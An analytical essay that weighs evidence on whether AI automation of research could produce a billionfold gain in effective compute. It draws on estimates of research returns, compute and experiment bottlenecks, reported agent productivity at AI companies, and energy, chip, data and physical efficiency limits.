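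*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence that research is getting harder. It found that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Over that period, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort produced roughly five doublings of density (an *r* of roughly 5). That is a high return, though people often cite the finding as evidence against an explosion. For the productivity of the whole American economy, the study's figures imply an *r* of only about a third, so doubling productivity takes about eight times as much research.

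The study defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers. In the model, each doubling takes more research than the last for any finite *r*, so research productivity falls even when *r* is above 1. A fixed number of human researchers therefore can't sustain exponential growth. Whether AI researchers could depends on how quickly their numbers and abilities grow.

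*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) used several statistical methods to estimate *r* for software. The estimate was about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test their changes in public. Estimates for some other kinds of software were above 1 but very uncertain. The main difficulty is measuring research input. Counts of papers or authors leave out private work, and an hour from a leading researcher counts the same as one from a beginner. Efficiency and effort also both tend to rise smoothly, so many different values of *r* can fit the data.

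At Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) used such estimates in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and concluded that an explosion driven by software alone was plausible. In a follow-up, Davidson and Houlden took 1.2 as their central value for *r*, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If *r* is 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and if it is 3.6, each takes 0.6 times as long. They let *r* fall as software approached its limits, which they guessed were between a millionfold and ten-quadrillionfold above present efficiency. A billionfold gain is within that guessed range.

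### How strong the loop is now

The simple model assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the speed of research. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with two quantities that researchers could measure. Progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if

(return to research) × (response of research to AI capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

They put the return to research at 1, based on estimates that efficiency, staff and computing capacity have each roughly tripled per year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to roughly double research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so replacing the older model with the newer one would have to make Anthropic's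 research about 15% more productive.

The actual response seems to be weaker. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues consider even that an overestimate.

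With a return of 1, a 9% response makes the product about 0.56. If outside inputs stopped growing, each doubling would take about 1.35 times as long as the last, almost the same as in the *r* = 0.7 row of the table. The thirtieth doubling would again take thousands of times as long as the first.

This result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year for all stages of training combined. With that figure and the others unchanged, the return rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% per point, so the loop would already sustain itself. An estimate of 2.5-fold a year raises the threshold to 18%. The growth of research input is also uncertain, because companies don't publish how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI agents.

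The response to capability is also unlikely to stay at 9%. GPT-1 and GPT-2 could not do useful research, so the step between them helped researchers far less than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, said that an acceleration could fizzle out for several reasons, but that they could not rule out a long and rapid one.

If better models earn more money, companies can buy more chips and data to improve the next models, which creates another feedback loop. This loop can sustain progress when the software loop is too weak, but it raises total output more than efficiency because it doesn't increase the cognitive work each chip does.

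A strong feedback loop could also be narrow. AI might improve quickly at tasks that a computer can check, including tuning its own algorithms, but slowly at less clearly defined work. Compute efficiency measured by loss or coding tests could then grow enormously without a similar gain in useful thought across the whole range of human work.

### When experiments are the bottleneck

Another objection, separate from the return to research (how much progress a unit of research brings), is that research takes more than thinking. AI researchers test ideas by training networks, and a faster thinker still has to wait for the chips to finish the training. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

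Suppose that a tenth of research time can't be sped up. If AI makes the rest a thousand times as fast, the work takes 0.1 + 0.9/1,000 of its former time, so research is 9.9 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would make research only ten times as fast. In the model with *r* = 1.2, this fixed tenth prevents the acceleration almost from the start. The second doubling takes about as long as the first, the tenth takes 25 times as long, and the thirtieth takes 2.6 million times as long. Without the fixed tenth, the thirtieth would take about one twenty-eighth as long as the first.

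The example assumes that more of one ingredient can't replace another. Economists describe how easily it can with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A July note by METR (2026) uses it to calculate the overall speed-up U when only coding gets faster:

U = [b·g^(σ−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here *b* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and *g* is how many times faster coding becomes. If coding took half the time and becomes eight times as fast, research as a whole becomes 1.8 times as fast with σ = 0, when every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. It becomes 2.8 times as fast with σ = 1, and 4.5 times as fast with σ = 2, when researchers can get most of their results by writing more code. If coding became infinitely fast, research would still be only twice as fast with σ = 0, but the speed-up would have no limit with σ at 1 or above.

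In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour can replace compute. In their baseline model, the two replaced each other easily. In a second model, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour could hardly replace compute. Four companies over eleven years provide too little data to choose between the models.

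The disagreement is about whether new ideas have to be tested at full scale. A company with a hundred times the compute of its largest training run can do a hundred experiments of that size. If its total compute and its largest run both grow tenfold, it can still do only a hundred. Progress therefore needs ever more chips if full-scale tests are necessary, but depends much less on adding chips if small experiments are a good guide.

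One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, since a network can reach a given level of ability with less. AI researchers could also choose more informative experiments, find errors before a run starts and stop failing runs early. But these savings are limited. If 90% of a company's experiments are wasted, perfect choices would let it run at most ten times as many useful experiments with the same compute.

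Cheaper experiments help less if new methods work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches 100. They add that past progress may exaggerate the problem, because companies were expanding their compute quickly and so had reason to look mainly for methods that work well at large scale.

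Whitfill clarified in online comments that the paper is about what happens once AI can fully replace human researchers. Systems that only partly replace them might still speed up research considerably, but the remaining human work could become another bottleneck.

### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) combines several of these objections to argue against the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad puts the burden of proof on the hypothesis's defenders, because growth that fast, sustained for that long, would be extraordinary. He argues that ideas become harder to find, that a slowdown in any essential part of the process slows the whole, and that physical resources are finite. He also argues that intelligence tends to grow much more slowly than the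 resources put into it. In areas such as computer chess, performance has risen roughly linearly while computing power has grown exponentially.

Thorstad then examines two well-known philosophical defences. David Chalmers argued that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He pointed out that a fairly small difference in ability separated Alan Turing from an average person, yet Turing helped to invent the computer. Thorstad replies that one large payoff doesn't show that the payoffs will continue generation after generation. Nick Bostrom described the growth of intelligence as the effort applied to improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Thorstad accepts this as a way to describe growth, but finds too little evidence that the resistance would stay low.

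The fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites is compatible with a return well above 1, which weakens the argument from harder ideas. His argument about slow growth in intelligence depends on the scale used to measure it. The Epoch index also rises roughly in a straight line as compute grows exponentially, but if each point adds a fixed percentage to research effort, that straight line means exponential growth in research effort. Whether gains can feed further gains then depends on whether that percentage is above the threshold.

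Defenders of an explosion can also offer better evidence than they could when Thorstad wrote. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters whether the growth of effective compute would triple for a two-year period before 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Within about a year of that survey, METR found evidence that the pace of progress at one leading company had roughly doubled.

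Thorstad's argument is strongest against the full billionfold gain. Returns have to remain high for thirty doublings, with no bottleneck stopping them, and a few years of rapid progress provide evidence about only the first few.

### AI at work on AI research

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks changed over these months, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

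Doubling an agent's success rate doesn't double the speed of research. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher then does the task. At a 23% success rate, the researcher spends an average of 2.8 hours per task, which is 7% faster than working without the agent. At 46%, the average is 2.1 hours, which is about 40% faster. If delegating and checking take a full hour, using the agent wastes time at 23% and makes the researcher only 15% faster at 46%.

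Success also varies widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. If a project needed one training-run check and one such coding task, and the results were independent, the agents would complete both without help about one time in five.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) warns that the least automatable tasks will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Planning made up only a tiny fraction of what agents wrote, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. When security restrictions cut the compute for one group of models by 59% in a week,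 researchers moved about 85% of the freed capacity to other models, so they clearly had more experiments to run than they had compute for.

The agents use a lot of compute. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work at OpenAI, and by October the average was 5.7 per researcher. The median researcher's use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. These figures measure input, and much of the extra research the agents bring could come from more computation rather than more thought per computation. Surveys of researchers have a different weakness, because a gain in speed can overstate the gain in value. A researcher may use AI to build a data display that would once have taken days but matters little to the project, so METR (2026) asked technical workers about the value of their work as well as its speed.

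According to Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The index relies partly on Claude's own ratings and, like OpenAI's figures, measures how research is done rather than how much progress it produces.

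METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much progress itself has sped up, using internal test results, compute and staffing data, surveys and interviews. Its central estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate on well-defined tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but outsiders can't check that share because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

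Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's further conclusion that it saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. But the pace can also double because of a loop too weak to sustain itself. With steadily growing outside inputs, a loop with a strength of 0.5 eventually doubles the pace of progress, since 1/(1 − 0.5) is 2, and then adds no further acceleration. To distinguish this from a self-sustaining loop, METR would have to see whether the pace keeps rising.

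### Have discoveries accelerated?

If AI were making research much more productive in general, discoveries should be arriving faster outside the AI companies too. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) checked public records for a change of pace around the start of the year. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 39 by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. Mathematics had probably accelerated, though METR found this hard to measure. It has moved quickly since then. By Todd's count, hundreds of important open problems had been solved by October.

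METR found no clear acceleration in the optimisation of algorithms, the kind of discovery closest to what a self-improving system needs. It examined seven records, including the strength of Stockfish on fixed hardware, which has risen by about 50 Elo points a year since 2013 with no sign of a change in pace. Another was a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. The training time needed to reach that loss fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or nine to ten doublings of efficiency, but the five contributions credited to AI account for only a small part of the gain.

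Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest one possible reason. They compare an AI agent to a robot that can pick only the apples within its reach. The agent quickly finds the easy improvements and then stops making progress, unless a better model can find harder ones. Few easy improvements remain in a contest that human experts have worked on for years. People have also spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on using it to speed up chess programs, so the records may partly reflect the difference in spending.

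AI companies may also be making such discoveries and keeping them secret, though Google DeepMind and OpenAI have announced some. Google's AlphaEvolve system made one important calculation in training the Gemini models 23% faster, which reduced total training time by 1%. Even if that calculation took no time, total training time would fall by only about 5%, which is a small example of the bottleneck problem.

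## Energy, chips, data and the physical limits of size

Even if AI speeds up research, each new training run still needs electricity, chips and data. Epoch AI's August 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest run that each of these would allow by the end of the decade. It also considered latency, the unavoidable delay as signals pass through a network.

The largest training run with a published compute estimate produced OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI's estimate, published by Our World in Data. Larger runs may exist, because Epoch AI has no compute estimate for about half of the notable models in its database, including many of the newest.

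| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in operations | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 11 to 320 |
| Power across a US network of data centres | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 21 to 2,100 |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 110 to 5,300 |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 64 to 210,000 |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 3,200 to 110,000 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 210 times Astra's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Training compute has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and at that pace a run of this size would arrive around the middle of 2030, so the forecast still looks reachable. A billionfold increase does not look reachable, because even the highest figure in the table is almost 5,000 times too small.

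### Power and chips

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. It based its estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips with 27 megawatts of power capacity. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times larger but would need only about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that lower-precision arithmetic would double that efficiency, and that the run would last three times as long.

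Later estimates are somewhat higher. A frontier training run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), while the largest American power plant generates about 7 GW. Companies can exceed the limits of a single site by linking several with optical fibre. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. That run would need a third of the 30 GW that Epoch AI estimates would power all the AI chips sold by major manufacturers as of 2025.

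Most of the recent growth in computing capacity has come from using more power. Epoch AI found that since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power capacity has doubled about every ten months. Computing capacity therefore grew 3.3-fold a year and power capacity 2.3-fold, so computing capacity per watt rose by about 43% a year. This matches Epoch AI's separate estimate that AI chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for about 30% of the growth and extra power for 70%.

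Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI thinks this may stop after 2027. Developers don't want to spend a year training a model with methods that become outdated before it is finished. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* warned that growth could also slow because larger data centres take longer to build, citing Meta's Hyperion site, expected in late 2029 or 2030. By June 2026, however, Epoch AI projected that Hyperion would take the record for computing capacity at the start of 2028.

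If current trends continued, the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers*. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* therefore lists a change in investor sentiment among the most likely causes of a slowdown, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

### Why more chips can't always make training faster

A network trains in steps, processing a batch of tokens in each one, and the optimiser adjusts the parameters before the next batch begins. Chips can share the work within a batch, but signals have to pass through the layers one after another, first forwards and then backwards, so adding chips can't shorten a step below the time this takes. Developers can put more tokens in each batch instead, but beyond the "critical batch size" the extra tokens improve the adjustment very little.

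If a step takes at least a tenth of a second and the largest useful batch is 100 million tokens, a nine-month run can complete at most about 240 million steps and process 24 quadrillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the network would have about 1.2 quadrillion parameters and the run would take 1.7 × 10³² operations, slightly above the top of Epoch AI's range for latency. A run a billion times the size of Astra's would need about 75 times as many tokens as this nine-month run and, without faster steps or larger batches, would last 56 years.

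Moving data causes another delay. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, warns that as models grow, chips may spend more of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so each added chip would contribute less. The paper suggests that new kinds of hardware or faster links could reduce the problem.

### Text and synthetic data

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by half by 2030. Images, audio and video might triple the usable data. After adjusting for quality and repeated use of the same data, it estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens.

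The available data is enough for several more generations of models but not for a billionfold increase in compute. Under the Chinchilla balance, that increase would require about 32,000 times as much data. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens would become 480 quadrillion, or 24 times Epoch AI's highest estimate of the supply.

The essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that natural text will run out at about the same time as training compute starts growing three to four times more slowly, between 2027 and 2029. A billionfold increase in compute takes about 14 years at the present rate of 4.3-fold a year, and would take 43 to 57 years at the slower pace.

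Models can write their own training data, but a model that simply trains on its own output over and over levels off or gets worse. Genewein and colleagues see more promise in using extra computation to improve the output before training the next model on it. AlphaZero learned board games in much this way. Its search found better moves than the network alone would have chosen, and the network then learned to predict them. Simulated worlds can also provide experience in any quantity, if they are accurate enough.

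Synthetic data of this kind can make up for a shortage of text, but it takes more compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a model has to write 100 tokens of attempts and reasoning for each one worth keeping, generation takes 200 operations per parameter for each token kept, and the total with training is about 34 times what training on existing text would take. The extra compute may be worthwhile in mathematics or programming, where a computer can pick out the correct attempts. In other subjects it is harder to tell which tokens are worth keeping.

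### The energy for a billionfold run

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A run a billion times larger would take 5 × 10³⁵ operations. An H100 chip can do up to 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second and draws about 1,700 watts including cooling and other equipment, which gives roughly 10¹² operations per joule. The larger run would therefore use 5 × 10²³ joules. The world uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules of energy a year, so the run would use more than 800 years of the world's energy.

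Real training runs are less efficient than the chip's maximum suggests. Training Llama 3.1 took 4 × 10²⁵ operations over 72 days. If the run used its full 27 megawatts of capacity throughout, it achieved only about 2.4 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, partly because it used more precise numbers. Epoch AI's assumptions for 2030 imply about eight times as many operations per joule.

Companies also differ a good deal in the size of their starting runs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), this figure includes reinforcement learning. McCandlish credited many recent gains to better algorithms. He was describing most of the models, not all of them, so Anthropic's largest may have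 used more.

| Starting run and assumptions | Energy in joules | Years of present world energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, 10¹² operations per joule | 5 × 10²³ | 830 |
| GPT-6 Astra, same efficiency | 9.4 × 10²³ | 1,600 |
| A Claude model at 10²⁶ operations, same efficiency | 10²³ | 170 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Llama 3.1's efficiency | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 6,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra, efficiency expected for 2030 | 4.9 × 10²³ | 820 |
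| GPT-6 Astra, with a billion times the parameters and a billion times the data | 9.4 × 10³² | 1.6 trillion |

The answer depends most on which quantity grows a billionfold. The choice of starting run and chip efficiency changes it by a factor of about 40. If parameters and data both grow a billionfold, compute and energy grow by a factor of a billion squared. If compute grows a billionfold and the increase is divided well between parameters and data, the network becomes only about 32,000 times larger.

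A network could in principle have a billion times the parameters without this increase in energy use if it left nearly all of them idle for each token, as a mixture of experts does. It would still have to store them all. A trillion-parameter network enlarged a billionfold would take up 10²¹ bytes at one byte per parameter. Holding it in fast memory would take about 12 billion H100s, more than one for every person alive.

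If Astra is the starting point and hardware performs 10¹² operations per joule, a year-long run would draw about 3 × 10¹⁶ watts, or a sixth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. According to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of all electricity. Giving them the entire electricity supply, which is only part of the world's energy use, would have increased their consumption only 67-fold.

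Chips will improve before anyone could attempt such a run. At the present pace, a billionfold increase takes 14 years. If their efficiency rose by 40% a year over that time, it would improve about 120-fold. The Astra-based run would then need as much energy as the world now uses in 13 years, instead of 1,600.

### How much room chips have

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit. It equals *kT* ln 2, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A present-day chip performs 10¹² operations per joule, so each operation uses 10⁻¹² joules, about 350 million times the limit. Because an operation involves much more than erasing one bit, the possible improvement is probably smaller than this nearly billionfold gap.

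Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* explains why the practical limit is higher than the Landauer limit. Heat can flip a switch that uses very little energy. The chance of an error is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy of the switch. A switch fails about 2% of the time at 0.1 electronvolts, but only about twice in 10¹⁷ operations at 1 electronvolt. One electronvolt is about 56 times the Landauer limit, so reliable switching reduces the room for improvement to about six millionfold.

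Multiplying two small numbers takes many switches. If we roughly assume 10,000 per operation, energy efficiency could still improve about 600-fold. Cannell also allows about ten short pieces of wire for each switch, each using as much energy as the switch, which reduces the possible gain to about 60-fold. This is consistent with Cannell's estimate that chips in 2021 used 10 to 100 times as much energy as the practical minimum. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a 60-fold gain would take about 12 years.

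Better algorithms would then have to provide the remaining factor of about 17 million for a billionfold gain in efficiency. Davidson and Houlden at Forethought guessed a range for software improvement that includes this factor, but reaching a billion would also require the full improvement in chips.

### Is the brain near its limit?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, as Moravec estimates, it does 5 × 10¹² operations per joule, about five times as many as a present-day chip. Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ operations per second would make that 500 times as many. Cannell argues that evolution has already made most of the possible efficiency gains and that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the minimum energy for a computer of its size.

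Sending signals through all the brain's wiring takes about 1 watt if each bit uses one electronvolt per nanometre travelled. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, does something like a multiplication by letting charged particles through, and needs many particles for an accurate result. Cannell calculates that this takes another 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. He puts the brain's actual use at about 10 watts, half the usual figure, so it isn't far above the two estimates combined.

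The brain also saves energy by storing each connection's strength at the synapse where it is needed. A chip has to fetch these numbers from memory. By Cannell's estimate, moving the 10¹⁵ bits of a brain-sized network over three centimetres takes almost 3,000 joules, so doing it a hundred times a second takes about 300 kilowatts. The brain sends only the neurons' outputs over such distances, and there are about 10,000 times fewer of these than connections. On a chip, the energy for moving data grows with the number of connections, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to gain efficiency by adding more.

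If Cannell is right, hardware as efficient as the brain could improve little further, so better hardware could contribute little to an intelligence explosion. There is good reason to doubt this, because the Landauer limit applies to erasing a bit, not moving it, and so doesn't by itself require an electronvolt for every nanometre of wire. Optical fibres use far less energy. Cannell accepts this for long distances but considers optical parts too bulky for the short connections that dominate a chip.

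The calculation also covers only ordinary computing, which erases information. A reversible computer would keep enough information to undo each step and could in principle use less energy per operation than the Landauer limit. It would have to run slowly to do so, and nobody has built one large enough to compete with ordinary chips. Cannell's conclusion is therefore more convincing for today's kind of hardware than for every physically possible machine.

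Hardware that works near its physical limit can still run an inefficient method. If someone takes a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers, their brain uses about 1,200 joules. A computer uses at most about a billionth of a joule for the same calculation, which makes it about a trillion times as efficient. The brain has to use a vast network for a task that needs only a small circuit. Cannell's essay leaves aside whether the brain's learned methods suit important tasks, so it doesn't limit this kind of gain. Nobody knows how many other kinds of thinking have a shortcut as good as the one for multiplication.

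### Tenfold growth a year

Genewein and colleagues reach a billionfold increase much sooner because they count effective compute. They estimate that each year compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten.

At the unrounded rate, effective compute grows a billionfold in about eight and a half years. Cheaper hardware contributes a factor of 32, better algorithms about 12,000 and higher spending about 2,500. Higher spending buys more computing without making it more efficient, so the efficiency gain comes only from hardware and algorithms, which together increase effective compute per dollar about 390,000-fold.

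That much extra spending is not realistic. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. A 2,500-fold increase would bring its annual spending to about $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy. Even if investment stops growing, Genewein and colleagues expect the compute cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year, which makes it a million times cheaper in ten years and a billion times cheaper in fifteen. That would be a true gain in efficiency, but it applies to tasks that AI can already do, and some of those will reach a minimum size or cost well before then.

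The paper is mainly about how AI could advance from human level to superintelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms large groups of human experts in almost every field. Its example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. Scaling is one of four possible routes, along with new kinds of AI, groups of cooperating systems and self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues expect that training compute and model size can grow by a few more factors of ten.

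Some of the obstacles Genewein and colleagues list would remain even with unlimited power and chips. One is the "abstraction barrier", the possibility that a model trained on human ideas can recombine them but can't form fundamentally new ones. They doubt that a present-day model trained only on texts from before Newton could arrive at general relativity, however many tokens it had. No one can run this experiment at full scale because too little text survives from that time. Another obstacle is evaluation, since training a system to be better than any human expert requires some way to recognise better answers. They leave open whether any of these obstacles would stop progress or only slow it.

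### Many copies, running fast

A company can use extra computing capacity to train or run more models instead of building one larger network. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, projected that by the end of 2027 a single Microsoft site would be able to do over 225 training runs of GPT-4's size every month. Each run would still produce a model of GPT-4's size, and doing more runs would not improve efficiency. A company can also run as many copies of a finished model as its chips allow.

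Running copies is a far more practical way to increase total work a billionfold. Cannell estimated that a chip doing about as many operations as a brain uses around 300 watts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to cover cooling and other equipment, which brings the total to 750 watts per chip. A billion such chips would draw 750 GW, about a quarter of the world's average electricity supply, not counting the extra power needed to move data for brain-sized networks. That is still 40,000 times less power than the one-year training run a billion times Astra's size would need.

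Running more copies does reduce the average computation per answer if training is included. Suppose that training takes 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, as Astra's did, and each answer takes 10¹⁴, Ostrovsky's rough figure for a chatbot. After a billion answers, each answer's share of the training is 9,400 times larger than the computation for the answer itself. With a billion times as many answers, this share is negligible. The total computation per answer has then fallen about 9,400-fold, and more copies can't reduce it much further.

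Better ways of running models provide a separate gain. Epoch AI found that the capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could handle about 1.8 times as much work.

Running a computer faster gets more done in the same time, but doesn't necessarily save energy. In Cannell's example, an artificial brain that uses 10 watts at about a thousand steps per second would use 10 megawatts at a billion. It could do a year's thinking in 32 seconds, but would use as much energy as the slower one uses in a year. If it were the size of a human brain, it would also become hotter than the surface of the sun. Engineers would have to spread it out, and the longer distances would slow it down.

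Genewein and colleagues consider it hard to deny that millions or billions of fast human-level systems would together amount to a superintelligence, even if no single one was smarter than a person. What they could accomplish would depend on the task. A billion copies can check a billion separate cases at once, but they can't finish a year-long medical trial in a day. The copies may also make the same mistakes, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much nearly identical models gain from working together.
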